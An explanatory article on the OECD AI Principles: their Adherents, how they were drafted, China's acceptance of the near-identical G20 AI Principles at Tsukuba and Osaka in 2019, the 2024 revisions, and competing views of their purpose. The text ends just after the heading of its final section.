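# The OECD AI Principles between democracies and China, and the G20's 2019 agreement in Japan

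## The OECD AI Principles and the countries that have signed them

The OECD AI Principles are guidelines for artificial intelligence that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) adopted on 22 May 2019. They were the first AI standard agreed between governments. The signatories, most of them rich democracies, promise to promote AI that respects human rights and democratic values. China has not signed, but in June 2019 it accepted the G20 AI Principles, which the G20 group of large economies took from the OECD text. China could accept one and not sign the other partly because of what kind of text the OECD Principles are and who can sign them.

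### A promise without legal force

The OECD, founded in 1961 and based in Paris, has 38 member countries. Governments use it to compare policies, collect statistics and write common standards. To join, a country must show that it is a democratic society committed to the rule of law and human rights, and that it has an open, free-market economy, according to *OECD Membership and the Values of the Organisation* (2018), a briefing from the Trade Union Advisory Committee to the OECD (TUAC).

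The OECD (2025) counted about 270 legal instruments in force in mid-2025, the vast majority of them not legally binding. Decisions of the OECD Council, the governing body on which every member sits, bind all members except those that abstain, but Recommendations are not binding. The AI Principles are set out in the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). The OECD defines a Recommendation as a "political commitment" to the principles in it, with an expectation that governments "will do their best to implement them".

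The OECD calls a government that has made this commitment an "Adherent", and "signing" is a loose term for becoming one. OECD members became Adherents together when the Council adopted the text, but non-members have to opt in individually.

Follow-up on the Principles is light. The Council told its Digital Policy Committee to report on implementation within five years of adoption, and the current text calls for another report within five years of the latest revision and then at least every ten years. The OECD also surveys national contact points twice a year about their AI policies. The OECD (2024) told its ministers that the survey reached 70 jurisdictions in early 2024, when only 46 countries had adhered. Adherents are therefore set apart by their public promise rather than by taking part in the survey.

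### Five principles and five recommendations

The text has two lists. The first contains principles for "AI actors", meaning anyone with an active part in the life of an AI system, including organisations that merely deploy or operate one. The Council recommends that Adherents promote and implement them. In the current wording, and in brief:

- 1.1, inclusive growth and well-being: steer AI towards benefits for people and the planet.
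- 1.2, rule of law, human rights and democratic values: respect them, fairness and privacy included, and keep the capacity for human oversight.
- 1.3, transparency and explainability: let people know when they are dealing with AI, and give those it harms the means to challenge its output.
- 1.4, robustness, security and safety: make systems that work properly even under foreseeable misuse, and that people can override, repair or retire.
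- 1.5, accountability: answer for the system's working, keep its decisions traceable and manage its risks at every stage.

The second list is for governments:

- 2.1: invest in AI research and development, and encourage private investment.
- 2.2: foster the data, computing power and networks that AI needs.
- 2.3: shape policy so that trustworthy systems can move from the laboratory into use.
- 2.4: equip people with skills and help workers through changes in the labour market.
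- 2.5: co-operate with other countries on knowledge, technical standards and measurement.

Clause 1.2 gives the Principles their political character. Under it, AI actors should "respect the rule of law, human rights, democratic and human-centred ..." at every stage of a system's life. The Council revised the wording in 2024, but the summary that the OECD issued in 2019 already included the rule of law, human rights and democratic values. The clause gives examples, including non-discrimination, dignity, privacy and labour rights. The Council defined five terms at the start of the Recommendation, including "AI system" and "stakeholders", but did not define democratic values there or in the clause.

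The wording is also soft, with almost every provision using "should" and those in the second list often using "should consider" or "as appropriate". A government can sign without changing its laws, let alone its form of government, which helps explain why the Adherents include such different political systems.

### Who wrote the text

In May 2018 the OECD's committee on digital policy agreed to form an expert group, which met four times between September 2018 and February 2019. The committee turned the group's output into a draft and approved it at a special meeting on 14 and 15 March. The Council adopted it two months later.

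The OECD has published a list of the group's members. Wonki Min, a South Korean vice-minister, chaired the group. Of the 55 members, 33 were in the delegations of national governments or the European Commission. The others included trade unionists, academics, privacy campaigners, and staff of IBM, Microsoft, DeepMind and OpenAI.

Some of the government delegates came from outside the OECD. Russia had two, an official of its economics ministry and a researcher on the digital economy. Singapore and the United Arab Emirates had one each, and the UAE's AI ministry also hosted one of the meetings. Nobody on the list came from a Chinese ministry, company or university.

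The drafting was open to non-members of the OECD, including governments that are not liberal democracies. Russia and the United Arab Emirates took part but were not among the first Adherents, while the six non-members that signed in May 2019 had no delegate in the drafting group.

### From 42 Adherents to 48

Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania adopted the principles along with the 36 countries that were then OECD members. These are the 42 countries in the title of AIhub's *Forty-two countries adopt new OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a reprint of the OECD's press release. The Brussels news service Agence Europe noted in *OECD adopts recommendation on ethical dimension of artificial intelligence* (2019) that the United States was on the list but China and several European Union members, including Bulgaria, Croatia and Cyprus, were not.

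Colombia and Costa Rica have since become OECD members, so they now count as members rather than non-members, and the total is unchanged. Egypt, Malta, Singapore and Ukraine brought it to 46 by December 2023. These four had probably joined by July 2021, because *AI Watch*, a tracker of AI rules by the law firm White & Case, also gives a total of 46 for that month. If that is right, no government joined between then and December 2023, a period that includes the release of ChatGPT and the rush of AI policy after it.

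The next Adherent was the EU as a body. In April 2024 the European Commission announced that it intended to declare the EU's adherence, according to the Council of the European Union's *EU's adherence to the OECD Draft Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence* (2024). On 3 May the OECD (2024) put the total at 47, "now including the EU". Saudi Arabia followed in June 2025.

Published totals differ but can be reconciled. The OECD's undated overview page gives 47. Saudi Gazette's *Saudi Arabia joins OECD Recommendation on AI* (2025) lists the kingdom among ten non-member states that have adopted the text. The OECD last named the non-members in December 2023, when it listed 38 members and eight others. Adding the EU and Saudi Arabia brings the total to 48 Adherents, ten of them from outside the membership. Saudi Gazette's figure is therefore consistent if the EU counts as a state, and the OECD's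 47 most likely predates the Saudi signature. The OECD reports that Saudi Arabia joined the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) in February 2026, which indirectly confirms the signature because new GPAI members must adhere to the Recommendation under the conditions in the OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance*.

### A standard among democracies?

People often describe the Principles as a standard among democracies. The G20 is a convenient way to test that description because it includes large economies with different political systems. In June 2019, its members were 19 countries and the EU.

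| Position in June 2019 | G20 countries | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Adherent, OECD member | Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Mexico, South Korea, Türkiye, United Kingdom, United States | 11 |
| Adherent, not an OECD member | Argentina, Brazil | 2 |
| Not an Adherent | China, India, Indonesia, Russia, Saudi Arabia, South Africa | 6 |

In 2019, thirteen of the G20's 19 member countries had signed the OECD AI Principles and six had not, but the split did not separate democracies from the rest. India, Indonesia and South Africa, which choose their governments in competitive elections, had not signed, and neither had China, Russia or Saudi Arabia. Saudi Arabia, an absolute monarchy, has since signed. Outside the G20, Egypt has signed, while Croatia, a democracy, has not signed in its own name. The term "democracies" fits the OECD's members, which had to pass a democratic test to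 join (though some would now dispute Hungary or Türkiye), but not the Adherents as a whole.

Closeness to the OECD explains the 2019 pattern better. Of the six non-members that signed on the first day, Colombia and Costa Rica were already in accession talks, and the OECD's *The Secretary-General's Report to Ministers on Global Relations* (2021) names the other four among the countries that had asked for membership. According to the same report, Brazil had joined 99 OECD instruments and had requests pending for 45 more. Among the six G20 countries that stayed out, Russia had joined the most, with 27. The OECD had put Russia's accession process on hold in March 2014.

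This explanation has its own exceptions. Bulgaria and Croatia had also applied for OECD membership, but neither was an Adherent by the end of 2023. Saudi Arabia had joined only seven OECD instruments in 2021, fewer than China, yet it signed the AI Principles four years later. Weak ties to the OECD make a country less likely to sign, but do not prevent it from signing.

### China's place outside

China is not an OECD member, but it was free to ask to adhere to the Recommendation. At the end of the text, the Council invites non-Adherents to "take due account of, and adhere to" it, with no condition about their political system.

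A non-member starts by requesting adherence. The OECD counts requested and confirmed adherences separately, so a signature takes effect only after some form of approval. Committees discuss these requests, according to a passage on partner countries' rights in the OECD's March 2018 brochure *Active with the People's Republic of China*. The Council, which holds the organisation's decision-making power and acts by consensus, presumably makes the final decision. If so, a single member could block an applicant, and a request from China might have met resistance. But there is no sign that China made one. In May 2021, two years after the Principles were adopted, the OECD recorded nine Chinese adherences and no pending request for any instrument.

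China has been a "Key Partner" of the OECD since 2007, along with Brazil, India, Indonesia and South Africa. The OECD instruments it has joined are mostly technical. Those listed in the 2018 brochure are test codes for farm and forestry tractors (since 1988), declarations on science policy, aid and the exchange of tax data, and two tax conventions, one of which China had not yet ratified.

In 2015 China adhered to the OECD's Recommendation on Principles of Corporate Governance, which has the same legal form as the AI Principles and was also endorsed by the G20. With AI, China accepted the principles in the G20 but did not sign the OECD original. Given the 2015 precedent, neither the legal form nor the OECD label can have been an obstacle in itself. The subject matter may have been one, or the state of relations by 2019, but the precedent does not show which.

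There may also be a more mundane explanation, at least for China's absence from the drafting. The committee on digital policy set up the expert group, and that committee is not on the brochure's list of OECD bodies in which China took part. China had, however, held a place in the committee on science and technology policy since 2001. But two months before the expert group was set up, the OECD said in the same brochure that the participation of China and other Key Partners in writing new instruments was "crucial to ensure their global relevance".

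Relations have since become more guarded. *China Expert Group*, a page by Business at OECD, the employers' body that advises the organisation, describes a dialogue with China "in selected areas" that takes account of the country's position as a partner, competitor and "systemic rival" of OECD members.

The OECD's papers on its relationship with China record no Chinese explanation for staying outside the AI Principles and no Chinese objection to them, so any account of China's motive is inference. China and the OECD still had contact over AI. An expert from China's science ministry gave a presentation to an OECD working group on AI, and the group's results went into the OECD's report on how governments were implementing the Principles.

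## What the G20 agreed in 2019 and what China accepted

The OECD Council adopted the AI Principles on 22 May 2019, and they reached the G20 within three weeks, when ministers for trade and the digital economy met in Tsukuba, near Tokyo, on 8 and 9 June. The G20 leaders held their summit in Osaka on 28 and 29 June. Japan chaired both meetings and China joined the consensus at each, but the ministers and leaders treated the AI principles differently.

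### From Tsukuba to Osaka

The Japan Times (2019) reported on 8 June that AI was new to G20 talks. It treated it as an open question whether ministers could agree on the OECD's principles, and noted that China and Russia were taking part in the meeting but had not signed them. Ministers agreed on the principles that Saturday, the same day, according to a Kyodo news agency report reproduced on the Center for AI and Digital Policy's *G20 AND Artificial Intelligence* page.

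Such speed suggests that officials had settled the wording beforehand. The G20's Digital Economy Task Force, led by Yoichi Iida of Japan's communications ministry, prepared the language for both the ministers' statement and the summit communiqué, according to GPAI's profile page *Yoichi Iida*.

In their statement, the G20 ministers (2019) devoted four paragraphs to AI. They committed to "a human-centered approach to AI", guided by the G20 AI Principles, which they attached as an annex and called non-binding. They listed the headings of the five principles and described the rest of the annex as "guidance for consideration by policy makers". Most of the rest of these paragraphs covered investment, small firms, jobs and skills. The terms "human rights" and "democratic values" appear in the annex but not in the digital half of the statement.

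Three weeks later, the leaders of the G20 (2019) devoted two sentences to AI in the twelfth paragraph of their declaration. They committed to the same human-centred approach and said that they "welcome" the non-binding principles, "drawn from" the OECD Recommendation. Elsewhere they welcomed the Tsukuba statement as a whole. Welcoming the principles was a weaker act than agreeing to them, as the ministers had done by making the annex part of their own statement. The leaders expressed approval of a finished text, which gave it political weight. Iida's slides on the two meetings, *Ｇ２０茨城つくば貿易・デジタル経済大臣会合および大阪サミットの結果について* (2019), also use "agree" for the ministers and "welcome" for the leaders.

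Elsewhere in the declaration, the leaders use a stronger verb than they do for the AI principles. They "endorse" principles on infrastructure investment, which they call "our common strategic direction and high aspiration", and another set on protecting whistleblowers. This difference should not count for much, because the leaders' own ministers had already agreed the AI text. Still, accounts in which the leaders "endorsed" the AI principles slightly overstate the declaration's wording.

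The OECD (2019) published one such account the day after the summit. It also quotes Ángel Gurría, then the OECD's secretary-general, telling the leaders during their talks on the digital economy that they were affirming AI that "respects ethical and democratic values". Gurría put this political reading of the principles to the leaders in Osaka, so it was not a later addition by Western governments.

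### The annex beside the OECD text

In its annex, the G20 (2019) reproduced all ten numbered clauses of the OECD principles as they stood in May 2019, before the later revisions, with the same headings and sentences. The only differences are American spelling and some punctuation. At a session of the UN's Internet Governance Forum in Berlin that November, an OECD official called the two sets of principles "similar". Iida, who was moderating, replied that they were "identical", according to the captions in the Internet Governance Forum's *OF #39 Artificial Intelligence* (2019).

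Iida was right about the clauses, but the G20 replaced the text around them with one sentence and a footnote. In the OECD's version, the ten clauses are part of a formal Recommendation that also has a preamble, definitions and instructions.

| OECD text, May 2019 | G20 annex, June 2019 | Consequence for China |
|---|---|---|
| Preamble, citing the Universal Declaration of Human Rights | Absent | The annex ties "human rights" to no other document |
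| Definitions of five terms, including "AI actors" | Absent | A state agency that uses AI may or may not count as an "AI actor" |
| Adherents should "promote and implement" the principles | The G20 "supports" the principles | Approval, without a promise to carry them out |
| The principles are complementary and form a whole | Absent | More room to stress some principles and neglect others |
| Principles 1.1 to 1.5 | Same wording | China supports all five, human rights and democratic values included |
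| Adherents should implement recommendations 2.1 to 2.5 | Same wording, but the G20 only "takes note" | China has acknowledged this list without backing it |
| An OECD committee must write guidance, monitor implementation and report | Absent | The annex creates no review of what China does |
| Non-Adherents are welcome to adhere | Absent | Supporting the annex brings China no closer to signing the OECD text |

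Principle 1.2 of the G20 annex keeps the OECD wording that AI actors "should respect the rule of law, human rights and democratic values", which one would expect a negotiator to remove to accommodate China. The annex contains no reservation by China or anyone else, and its only footnote concerns the text's OECD origin.

It is less clear whom the clause covers. Under the OECD's definition, a police force running a face-recognition system is an AI actor. Without that definition, a government can read principle 1.2 as a rule for companies that doesn't apply to its own agencies.

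The recommendations in Section 2 of the annex are the part clearly meant for governments. The G20 "takes note" of them, which in diplomatic usage means acknowledging a text without endorsing it. Every G20 member, including China, supported the principles but only took note of the recommendations. This two-level wording is the Osaka compromise, although ministers agreed on it at Tsukuba.

China merely noted Section 2, although the section is mostly about research funding, data, infrastructure and skills, and China had launched its own national AI investment strategy in 2017. Two sentences in recommendation 2.5 were more awkward for a country outside the OECD. Under one, governments should "work together in the OECD and other global and regional fora", a phrase that the G20 copied unchanged. Under the other, they should "actively cooperate to advance these principles", which would have given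 governments the task of promoting the values in Section 1.

The reporting clause missing from the G20 text had placed the duty to report on the OECD's committee, not on the Adherents, so China gained less from its omission than it might seem. The G20 also made some use of Section 2 in 2020, a year after members had declined to endorse it. That July, its digital ministers repeated their support for the principles and collected examples of national policies under Section 2's headings, according to Digital Watch's *G20 Digital Ministers reiterate commitment to promoting human-centred AI*.

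### How the negotiators reached a common text

The fullest account from the time is a July 2019 news report by Science|Business, *Step by step, world leaders strive to find consensus on AI development*. It describes the United States and China as an "odd couple", both arguing for economic growth and national autonomy. The EU and Canada wanted international co-ordination to protect privacy and social solidarity. Japan acted as broker, and its senior officials travelled widely to gather support for the OECD's principles.

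Democracies also disagreed with one another about how far an international text should reach into national policy, and on this question the US was closer to China than to Canada or the EU. A State Department official told Science|Business that the US saw no need for a treaty on AI and preferred to continue the work at the OECD. Canada and France were pressing for a new international structure to oversee the technology.

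Iida's recollections are consistent with this, though they give little detail. In Berlin he thanked an American official, Robert Strayer, for "very strong support" during the G20 talks. Later in the session, after a Chinese participant had spoken, he said that reaching agreement with the Chinese government too had been "very impressive for me, personally". Since he was an experienced chair, the remark suggests that he had not taken China's consent for granted.

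Iida's slides summarize what ministers discussed at Tsukuba. Many countries spoke of AI's economic and social promise, and several described particular uses. Developing countries worried about jobs and widening inequality, and someone stressed that the principles had to be put into practice. Iida recorded no argument over human rights or democratic values, but a host's public summary is unlikely to report disputes, and officials may have argued about these issues before the ministers arrived.

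Other accounts also give Japan a central role. In *EU Member States G20 Digital Economy and Trade Ministerial* (2019), a statement from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), the EU and its member states thanked Japan for its leadership in the AI discussions. Jiang and Zhang (2026), scholars at Fudan University in China, credit Japan in *日本参与人工智能国际规则制定探究* with aligning the AI principles of the OECD, the G7 and the G20. They add that Japan supplied draft texts for international AI discussions, which they see as a way of writing Japanese interests into the rules.

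An earlier draft described the G20 principles as "based on" the OECD's work, but the final version changed this to "drawn from". According to Science|Business, the negotiators made the change for G20 members outside the OECD, including China and Russia, which did not want to seem to endorse a statement from an organization they did not belong to.

The split between "supports" and "takes note" was a compromise, but the text doesn't show who asked for it, and neither Iida nor Science|Business identified who did. The thirteen G20 countries that had signed the OECD text in May had already promised to implement both lists, so they had little need for weaker wording for the second. That suggests the request came from among the six that had not signed, but China was only one of them. The United States also guarded its national autonomy, and Japan may have proposed the split itself to head off objections.

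### Why China may have said yes

China's government has left no public explanation of its decision at Tsukuba, so the possible reasons rest on evidence of very different quality.

The best-supported explanation for China's acceptance is the forum. China sits in the G20 as an equal, and the dispute over "based on" is direct evidence that membership mattered to the countries outside the OECD. China also had a stake in the G20's discussions of the digital economy, which ministers traced in the Tsukuba statement to the Chinese presidency of 2016 and the Hangzhou summit.

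There is also some evidence that the principles overlapped with China's own policy. Nine days after the Tsukuba meeting, an expert group under China's science ministry issued its own AI principles. In Berlin, the Chinese participant said that her country's principles contained similar concepts, including "reliable", "responsible", "trustworthy" and "human-centric". She also stressed economic development and poverty reduction, but did not list human rights or democratic values. The overlap would explain China's support for most of Section 1, but not for its most political clause.

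The G20 text and the OECD Recommendation are both non-binding, so the lack of legal force does not explain why China accepted the first but did not sign the second. It did make acceptance easier. G20 ministers and leaders both wrote "non-binding" into their documents, and China has since accepted other non-binding guidelines, including the Carolina Principles on emerging technologies, which every G20 member endorsed according to The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026). A better candidate explanation is that the G20 text contains no promise to implement the principles, though no Chinese official is on record as giving this as a reason.

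The remaining explanation is courtesy towards the host, which is pure inference. Japan had put a lot of effort into the agreement, and the Japanese foreign ministry's *G20 Osaka Summit (Summary of Outcome)* presents Prime Minister Shinzo Abe as a chair who led participants towards common ground. China may have seen no benefit in disrupting the agreement over a non-binding annex. But governments could dissent publicly at Osaka when an issue mattered enough to them. On climate change, the United States restated its decision to leave the Paris Agreement while the other 19 members reaffirmed their commitment to it. China could have objected publicly too if it had found the words "democratic values" intolerable.

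### The gap since 2024

The OECD and G20 texts no longer match. The OECD Council updated its definition of an AI system in November 2023 and revised the principles themselves in May 2024. The G20 annex is a separate document with no provision for adopting these changes, so China's acceptance in 2019 does not cover the new wording.

The most visible change is to the heading of principle 1.2, which in 2019 was "human-centred values and fairness" in both texts. The OECD's heading is now "Respect for the rule of law, human rights and democratic values", with fairness and privacy added at the end. The clause beneath it already contained those three terms, so little changed in substance for Adherents. But the old heading allowed G20 ministers at Tsukuba to list all five principles in their statement without writing "human rights" or "democratic". They could not have done so with the new headings.

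Other additions are substantive:

- Under 1.2, AI actors should address misinformation and disinformation that AI amplifies, while respecting freedom of expression. Principle 1.4 has a related clause on the integrity of information.
- Under 1.4, people should be able to override, repair or safely decommission a system that risks causing undue harm or behaves in undesired ways.
- Under 1.5, risk management extends to human rights, labour rights and intellectual property, and involves suppliers and users as well as developers.

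China would probably find the disinformation clause the hardest of these to accept, because it refers to rights under international law. The clause on overriding unsafe systems is not politically sensitive in this way. Both judgements are guesses, because nobody has asked the G20 to agree to the new wording.

The revision made parts of the OECD text stricter but loosened the provision on explaining AI outputs. In the 2019 version, AI actors were to give people information that would let them understand an AI system's outcome. In the current version, they should provide plain information on how the system reached its output only "where feasible and useful". The G20 annex has no such qualification, so on this point China supports firmer wording than now applies to the OECD's Adherents.

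In November 2025, a year and a half after the OECD revised its AI Principles, G20 leaders reaffirmed their own text, the G20 AI Principles, at their summit in South Africa, according to Digital Policy Alert's *G20 Leaders adopted Declaration in South Africa Summit*.

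## Four views of what the Principles are for

People who agree on what China accepted in 2019 still disagree about what the Principles are for. American officials presented them as a common front of democracies, while OECD and Japanese officials wanted a minimum standard that rivals could share. China's government holds that global rules should come from the United Nations. Sceptics doubt that such general wording constrains anyone.

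### A common front of democracies

Michael Kratsios, President Donald Trump's deputy assistant for technology policy, presented the American view at the OECD Forum in Paris on 21 May 2019, the day before the Council adopted the Principles. He said that "America and like-minded democracies of the world" would commit to common AI principles for the first time. The full text of his speech is in LittleSis' *Referenced in g7 oecd talk Executive Order 13859*.

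Kratsios argued partly from values. He listed the democratic principles the signatories were reaffirming: freedom, the rule of law, privacy, respect for intellectual property, reciprocal markets and the dignity of the individual. Intellectual property and reciprocal markets are not in the five principles of 2019, but they were American grievances in the trade dispute with China. He also argued from competition, warning that a rush into heavy regulation would hand America's lead to authoritarian governments, and he praised the Principles for favouring a light touch.

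He did not name China, but he closed by inviting "every nation that shares our values" to join. That wording makes a country's absence look like a sign that it does not share those values.

Reporters did name China. In MIT Technology Review, Will Knight noted that the OECD does not include China and that the Principles seemed to contrast with China's use of AI, especially for face recognition and the surveillance of ethnic groups associated with dissent. National Observer's *Forty-two countries adopt principles for artificial intelligence* (2019) drew a similar contrast. The subheading of Flood's *OECD leads push for international ethics of AI standards* (2019) read "China refuses to play", which was too strong, since there is no record of China turning down an approach.

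By November American officials were making the comparison openly. At the Web Summit in Portugal, Kratsios urged Europe and other allies to unite against what he called China's "authoritarian" aims in AI and 5G (MeriTalk, 2019). In Berlin the same month, the State Department's Robert Strayer told the Internet Governance Forum that AI could follow two paths, one in line with "our shared values" and one not. His example of the second was face recognition in China, which he linked to the detention of more than a million people in camps. A few sentences later he complimented Japan on the G20 principles without mentioning that China had accepted them.

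There is evidence that the United States also had competition with the European Union in mind. An OECD official told the National Observer that it adopted the Principles partly to keep some control over international agreements on technology, because it worried that Europeans were becoming the world's rule-setters after their data protection law, the GDPR. If so, the Principles were meant to restrain European regulation as much as to counter China. Kratsios's speech connects the two aims. He thought democracies would lose to authoritarian states by over-regulating, so on his account restraining Europe was part of competing with China. That reasoning fits the Trump administration, but it does not show that the other 41 signatories joined for the same reason.

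### GPAI, a club built on the Principles

The Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) turned the idea of like-minded countries working together into an organisation. It began in late 2018, when Canada and France announced a plan for an expert panel on AI modelled on the one for climate change. They launched the partnership at the G7 summit in Biarritz in August 2019, according to ActuIA. The United States held back, and Kratsios, by then the country's chief technology officer, later told Fox News that the administration had found the plan "overly focused on regulation" and not focused enough on research and commercial use.

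In May 2020 the United States became the last G7 country to join the group's AI pact. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence Can Serve Democracy* (2020) reproduces the opening of a Wall Street Journal article in which Kratsios argued that nations faced "a stark choice" about which vision of AI would prevail. He cited reports that the Chinese Communist Party was using AI to find and punish critics of its response to the pandemic. In Chafkin's Bloomberg report, *U.S. Will Join G-7 AI Pact, Citing Threat From China* (2020), Kratsios admitted that the administration was generally sceptical of multilateral agreements but said this one mattered as a check on China's approach.

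Kratsios told Fox News that China "will not be able to join" the partnership because it was not meeting the standards of the principles on which the partnership was based. He was using the OECD Principles as a test for membership, a use not written into the text.

Fourteen countries and the EU founded GPAI on 15 June 2020. In the UK government's *Joint statement from founding members of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), they promised to support AI consistent with human rights and "our shared democratic values, as elaborated in the OECD Recommendation". They did not mention China. They planned research and practical projects on responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation. The OECD hosted the secretariat, and centres in Montréal and Paris supported the experts.

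Four years later the OECD and GPAI combined their work on AI. An OECD (2024) proposal listed cost and duplication among the reasons and promised GPAI countries outside the OECD an equal footing with OECD members. The partners announced the merger in New Delhi in July 2024, and the new GPAI started with 44 countries, according to the OECD (2024). In their declaration, GPAI members (2024) called on other countries to join, whether or not they belonged to the OECD.

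Besides adhering to the OECD Recommendation, a country that wants to join must now show an active role in advancing responsible AI "grounded in human rights", be able to nominate experts, and pay €20,000 a year. Existing members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an applicant. Malta and Saudi Arabia joined in February 2026, bringing the total to 46 countries plus the EU, according to the OECD. Arab News' *Saudi Arabia joins global AI alliance* (2026) reported that Saudi Arabia presented its entry as a step in its efforts to shape global AI governance.

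The membership fits Kratsios's argument only in part. China is still outside, as he predicted. But the members agreed to admit an absolute monarchy under a test of human rights, which is hard to reconcile with a partnership defined by democratic values. Some members have not been through that test. India, a founder, belongs to GPAI without being among the 48 Adherents, as do Senegal and Serbia. Egypt, Peru, Romania and Ukraine have signed the Principles but are not in GPAI. The list looks more like a group of countries willing to work with the OECD and acceptable to its members than a league of democracies.

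### A minimum that rivals can share

From the start, OECD officials wanted the Principles to reach beyond the organisation's members. "Our ambition goes far beyond our membership," Andrew Wyckoff, the OECD's director for science, technology and innovation, told reporters on the day of adoption. Even in Washington, some spoke of more than allies. Writing for the Commerce Department, Alexander (2019) said in *U.S. Joins with OECD in Adopting Global AI Principles* that the agreement ensured respect for democratic values, but also called it the first significant step in "a global approach".

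Japan wanted a common standard for practical reasons, before anyone proposed to make it a democratic one. Makiko Yamada, a vice-minister at the communications ministry, said at the Internet Governance Forum in 2019 that countries need a shared text to consult when they make policy, because AI systems connect to one another over networks, which multiplies their effects. Japan had brought a first list to a G7 ministers' meeting in 2016, with eight headings: transparency, user assistance, controllability, security, safety, privacy, ethics and accountability. The list had no heading for human rights or democratic values, although "ethics" may have partly covered them.

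Companies had their own reason to want an international agreement. The Disruptive Competition Project's *OECD Endorses Governing Principles on Artificial Intelligence*, an industry blog post of July 2019, argued that principles one government pursues alone may have only local effects, and that the G20's support introduced the OECD's ideas to countries across the globe.

People who hold this view see the G20 agreement as proof that it works. In Emerj's *The Principles of AI Governance*, an interview from July 2020, Karine Perset, who worked on AI policy at the OECD, described the agreement as the beginning of a global benchmark for policy and ethics, given the G20's economic weight and geographic spread. That month the OECD's Ángel Gurría promoted the Principles again to G20 digital ministers at a meeting hosted by Saudi Arabia, according to the Michael Dukakis Institute's *OECD’s Gurria Underscores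 AI Fairness at G-20 Meeting*. Jerry Sheehan, Wyckoff's successor, told Japan Spotlight in March 2024 that he saw the Principles as "common ground" between the many international efforts on AI. The aim was interoperability, meaning that national rules share enough terms and concepts to work together across borders, though Sheehan did not expect uniform laws.

A later study offers some support. Turobov (2025), in *The G20's Quiet Rebuttal to the AI Arms Race*, reported on an analysis of 71 official G20 documents that found steady co-operation on AI, in contrast to the usual account of a race between Washington and Beijing. Turobov argued that the G20 deliberately keeps AI governance separate from great-power rivalry, but that this leaves broader economic power largely unexamined. The finding is limited evidence of co-operation because G20 members publish what they have agreed, so their joint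 documents will show co-operation even if the negotiators disagreed sharply.

Some wanted the G20 to do more with its agreement. In a policy brief of 2020, written for the G20's network of think tanks, the Global Solutions Initiative proposed a Coordinating Committee for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence. Heads of state and leading non-state figures would sit on it under co-chairs who changed each year. It would have no power of enforcement and would issue no new rules. Its work would be to:

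- link the many bodies already dealing with AI, inside and outside the G20;
- track dangers, from AI-enabled cyberattacks to mass job losses, and give early warning of them;
- find gaps and conflicts between existing rules;
- consult civil society and countries outside the G20.

As a fallback, the brief suggested that the G20 could begin with a voluntary forum that met regularly and required no reform, since the committee would need money and every member's agreement. The Global Solutions Initiative expected resistance from large powers afraid of losing influence and from large companies that valued their informal access to the G20. It placed its hopes in middle powers, which have more to gain from multilateral bodies. The proposal assumed that China and the United States could run a joint institution while disagreeing about values, and called for a procedure for "tolerating ambiguity and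 conflict".

That ambiguity is also the position's weak point. Two governments can support the phrase "human rights and democratic values" and mean incompatible things by it, in which case the G20 text shows little more than agreement on wording. Sheehan came close to conceding this. When Japan Spotlight asked him about a new global consensus, he called it an ambition, because countries have different values and want different approaches. He said the OECD worked first with countries that shared its approach, and then with others on particular issues of mutual interest. His answer suggests a more modest defence, that governments can co-operate on safety testing or definitions without agreeing about democracy. But anyone who makes that defence gives up the claim that the most political clause of the Principles is common ground.

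### Rules from the United Nations

China's government starts with who takes part in AI governance. President Xi Jinping announced its Global AI Governance Initiative in a speech at the Belt and Road Forum on 18 October 2023 (Ge, Xie, Wang and colleagues, *关于人工智能全球治理的分析*, 2025). In the Initiative, China supported talks within the UN framework on creating an international body to govern AI. *China's vision for global AI governance* (2026), a commentary from CISS, a research centre at Tsinghua University, calls the Initiative the "normative foundation" of China's policy. It stresses respect for different development paths and argues that AI governance should not become a tool for technological containment.

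Chinese officials repeated the point in 2026. In May, Chen Jiachang, a vice-minister of science and technology, said at the UN that China was promoting AI governance within the UN framework, according to China Daily's *China Calls for Stronger Intl Cooperation on AI* (2026). Chen pointed to a resolution on helping countries build AI capacity, adopted by consensus in the General Assembly. In September, Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, said China always supports the UN as the "main channel" of global AI governance, according to Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026).

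China has also pressed this preference inside the G20. At the September 2026 ministers' meeting in North Carolina, which produced the Carolina Principles, vice commerce minister Jiang Chenghua supported the UN as the main channel for setting AI standards, according to the Shanghai business outlet Yicai (2026).

Countries other than China also have grounds to make this case. The UN has 193 member states, while the OECD Principles have 48 Adherents. Egypt is the only African country among the Adherents, and Senegal is the only one in GPAI. Perset acknowledged to the audience in Berlin in 2019 that Africa had not been closely involved. Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University argues in *Advancing global AI governance through joint endeavors* that poor infrastructure and dependence on foreign technology weaken developing countries' say in AI agendas and standards. Jiang lists the OECD, the G7, the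 G20 and UNESCO among the bodies that have launched initiatives, but still judges global mechanisms to be underdeveloped. Since UNESCO is a UN agency, the complaint is not simply that the wrong bodies are in charge.

The Initiative came four years after the decisions China's officials made in 2019, so their statements about forums do not explain those decisions. Guo and Jiang Chenghua did not mention the OECD Principles in the remarks that Xinhua and Yicai reported. It is reasonable to infer, though they have not said so, that they dislike the kind of arrangement in which a standard is written at the OECD and an American official then uses it as a reason to exclude China.

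Critics can answer that China objects to small groups mainly when it is not in them. China accepted the G20's AI principles even though the G20 leaves out most of the world's governments, and it has since backed a new organisation of its own, WAICO, outside the UN. China replies that its organisation is open. Foreign minister Wang Yi said in June 2026 that all parties were welcome to join (Zhao, 2026, *China welcomes wider participation in global AI cooperation body*). He spoke while the G7 was holding a summit in France to which China was not invited (Quartz, 2026). A month later Xi called for a "symphony of global cooperation" (Ng and Chan, 2026, *Xi offers AI olive branch to the world*). An open invitation does differ from GPAI's entrance test. China's conduct also need not contradict its doctrine, since a "main channel" allows for others, although such a flexible doctrine rules out very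 little.

If the rules moved to the UN, they could still include human rights. In 2019 Eileen Donahoe and Megan MacDuffee Metzger argued in the Journal of Democracy that landmark UN documents already contain the standards needed to make AI serve people, according to Democracy Digest's *Five ‘democratic’ principles to reconcile AI, dissent and rule of law*. They wanted UN standards to hold AI to universal rights, which is nearly the opposite of China's aim of making room for different paths.

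### Too general to constrain anyone

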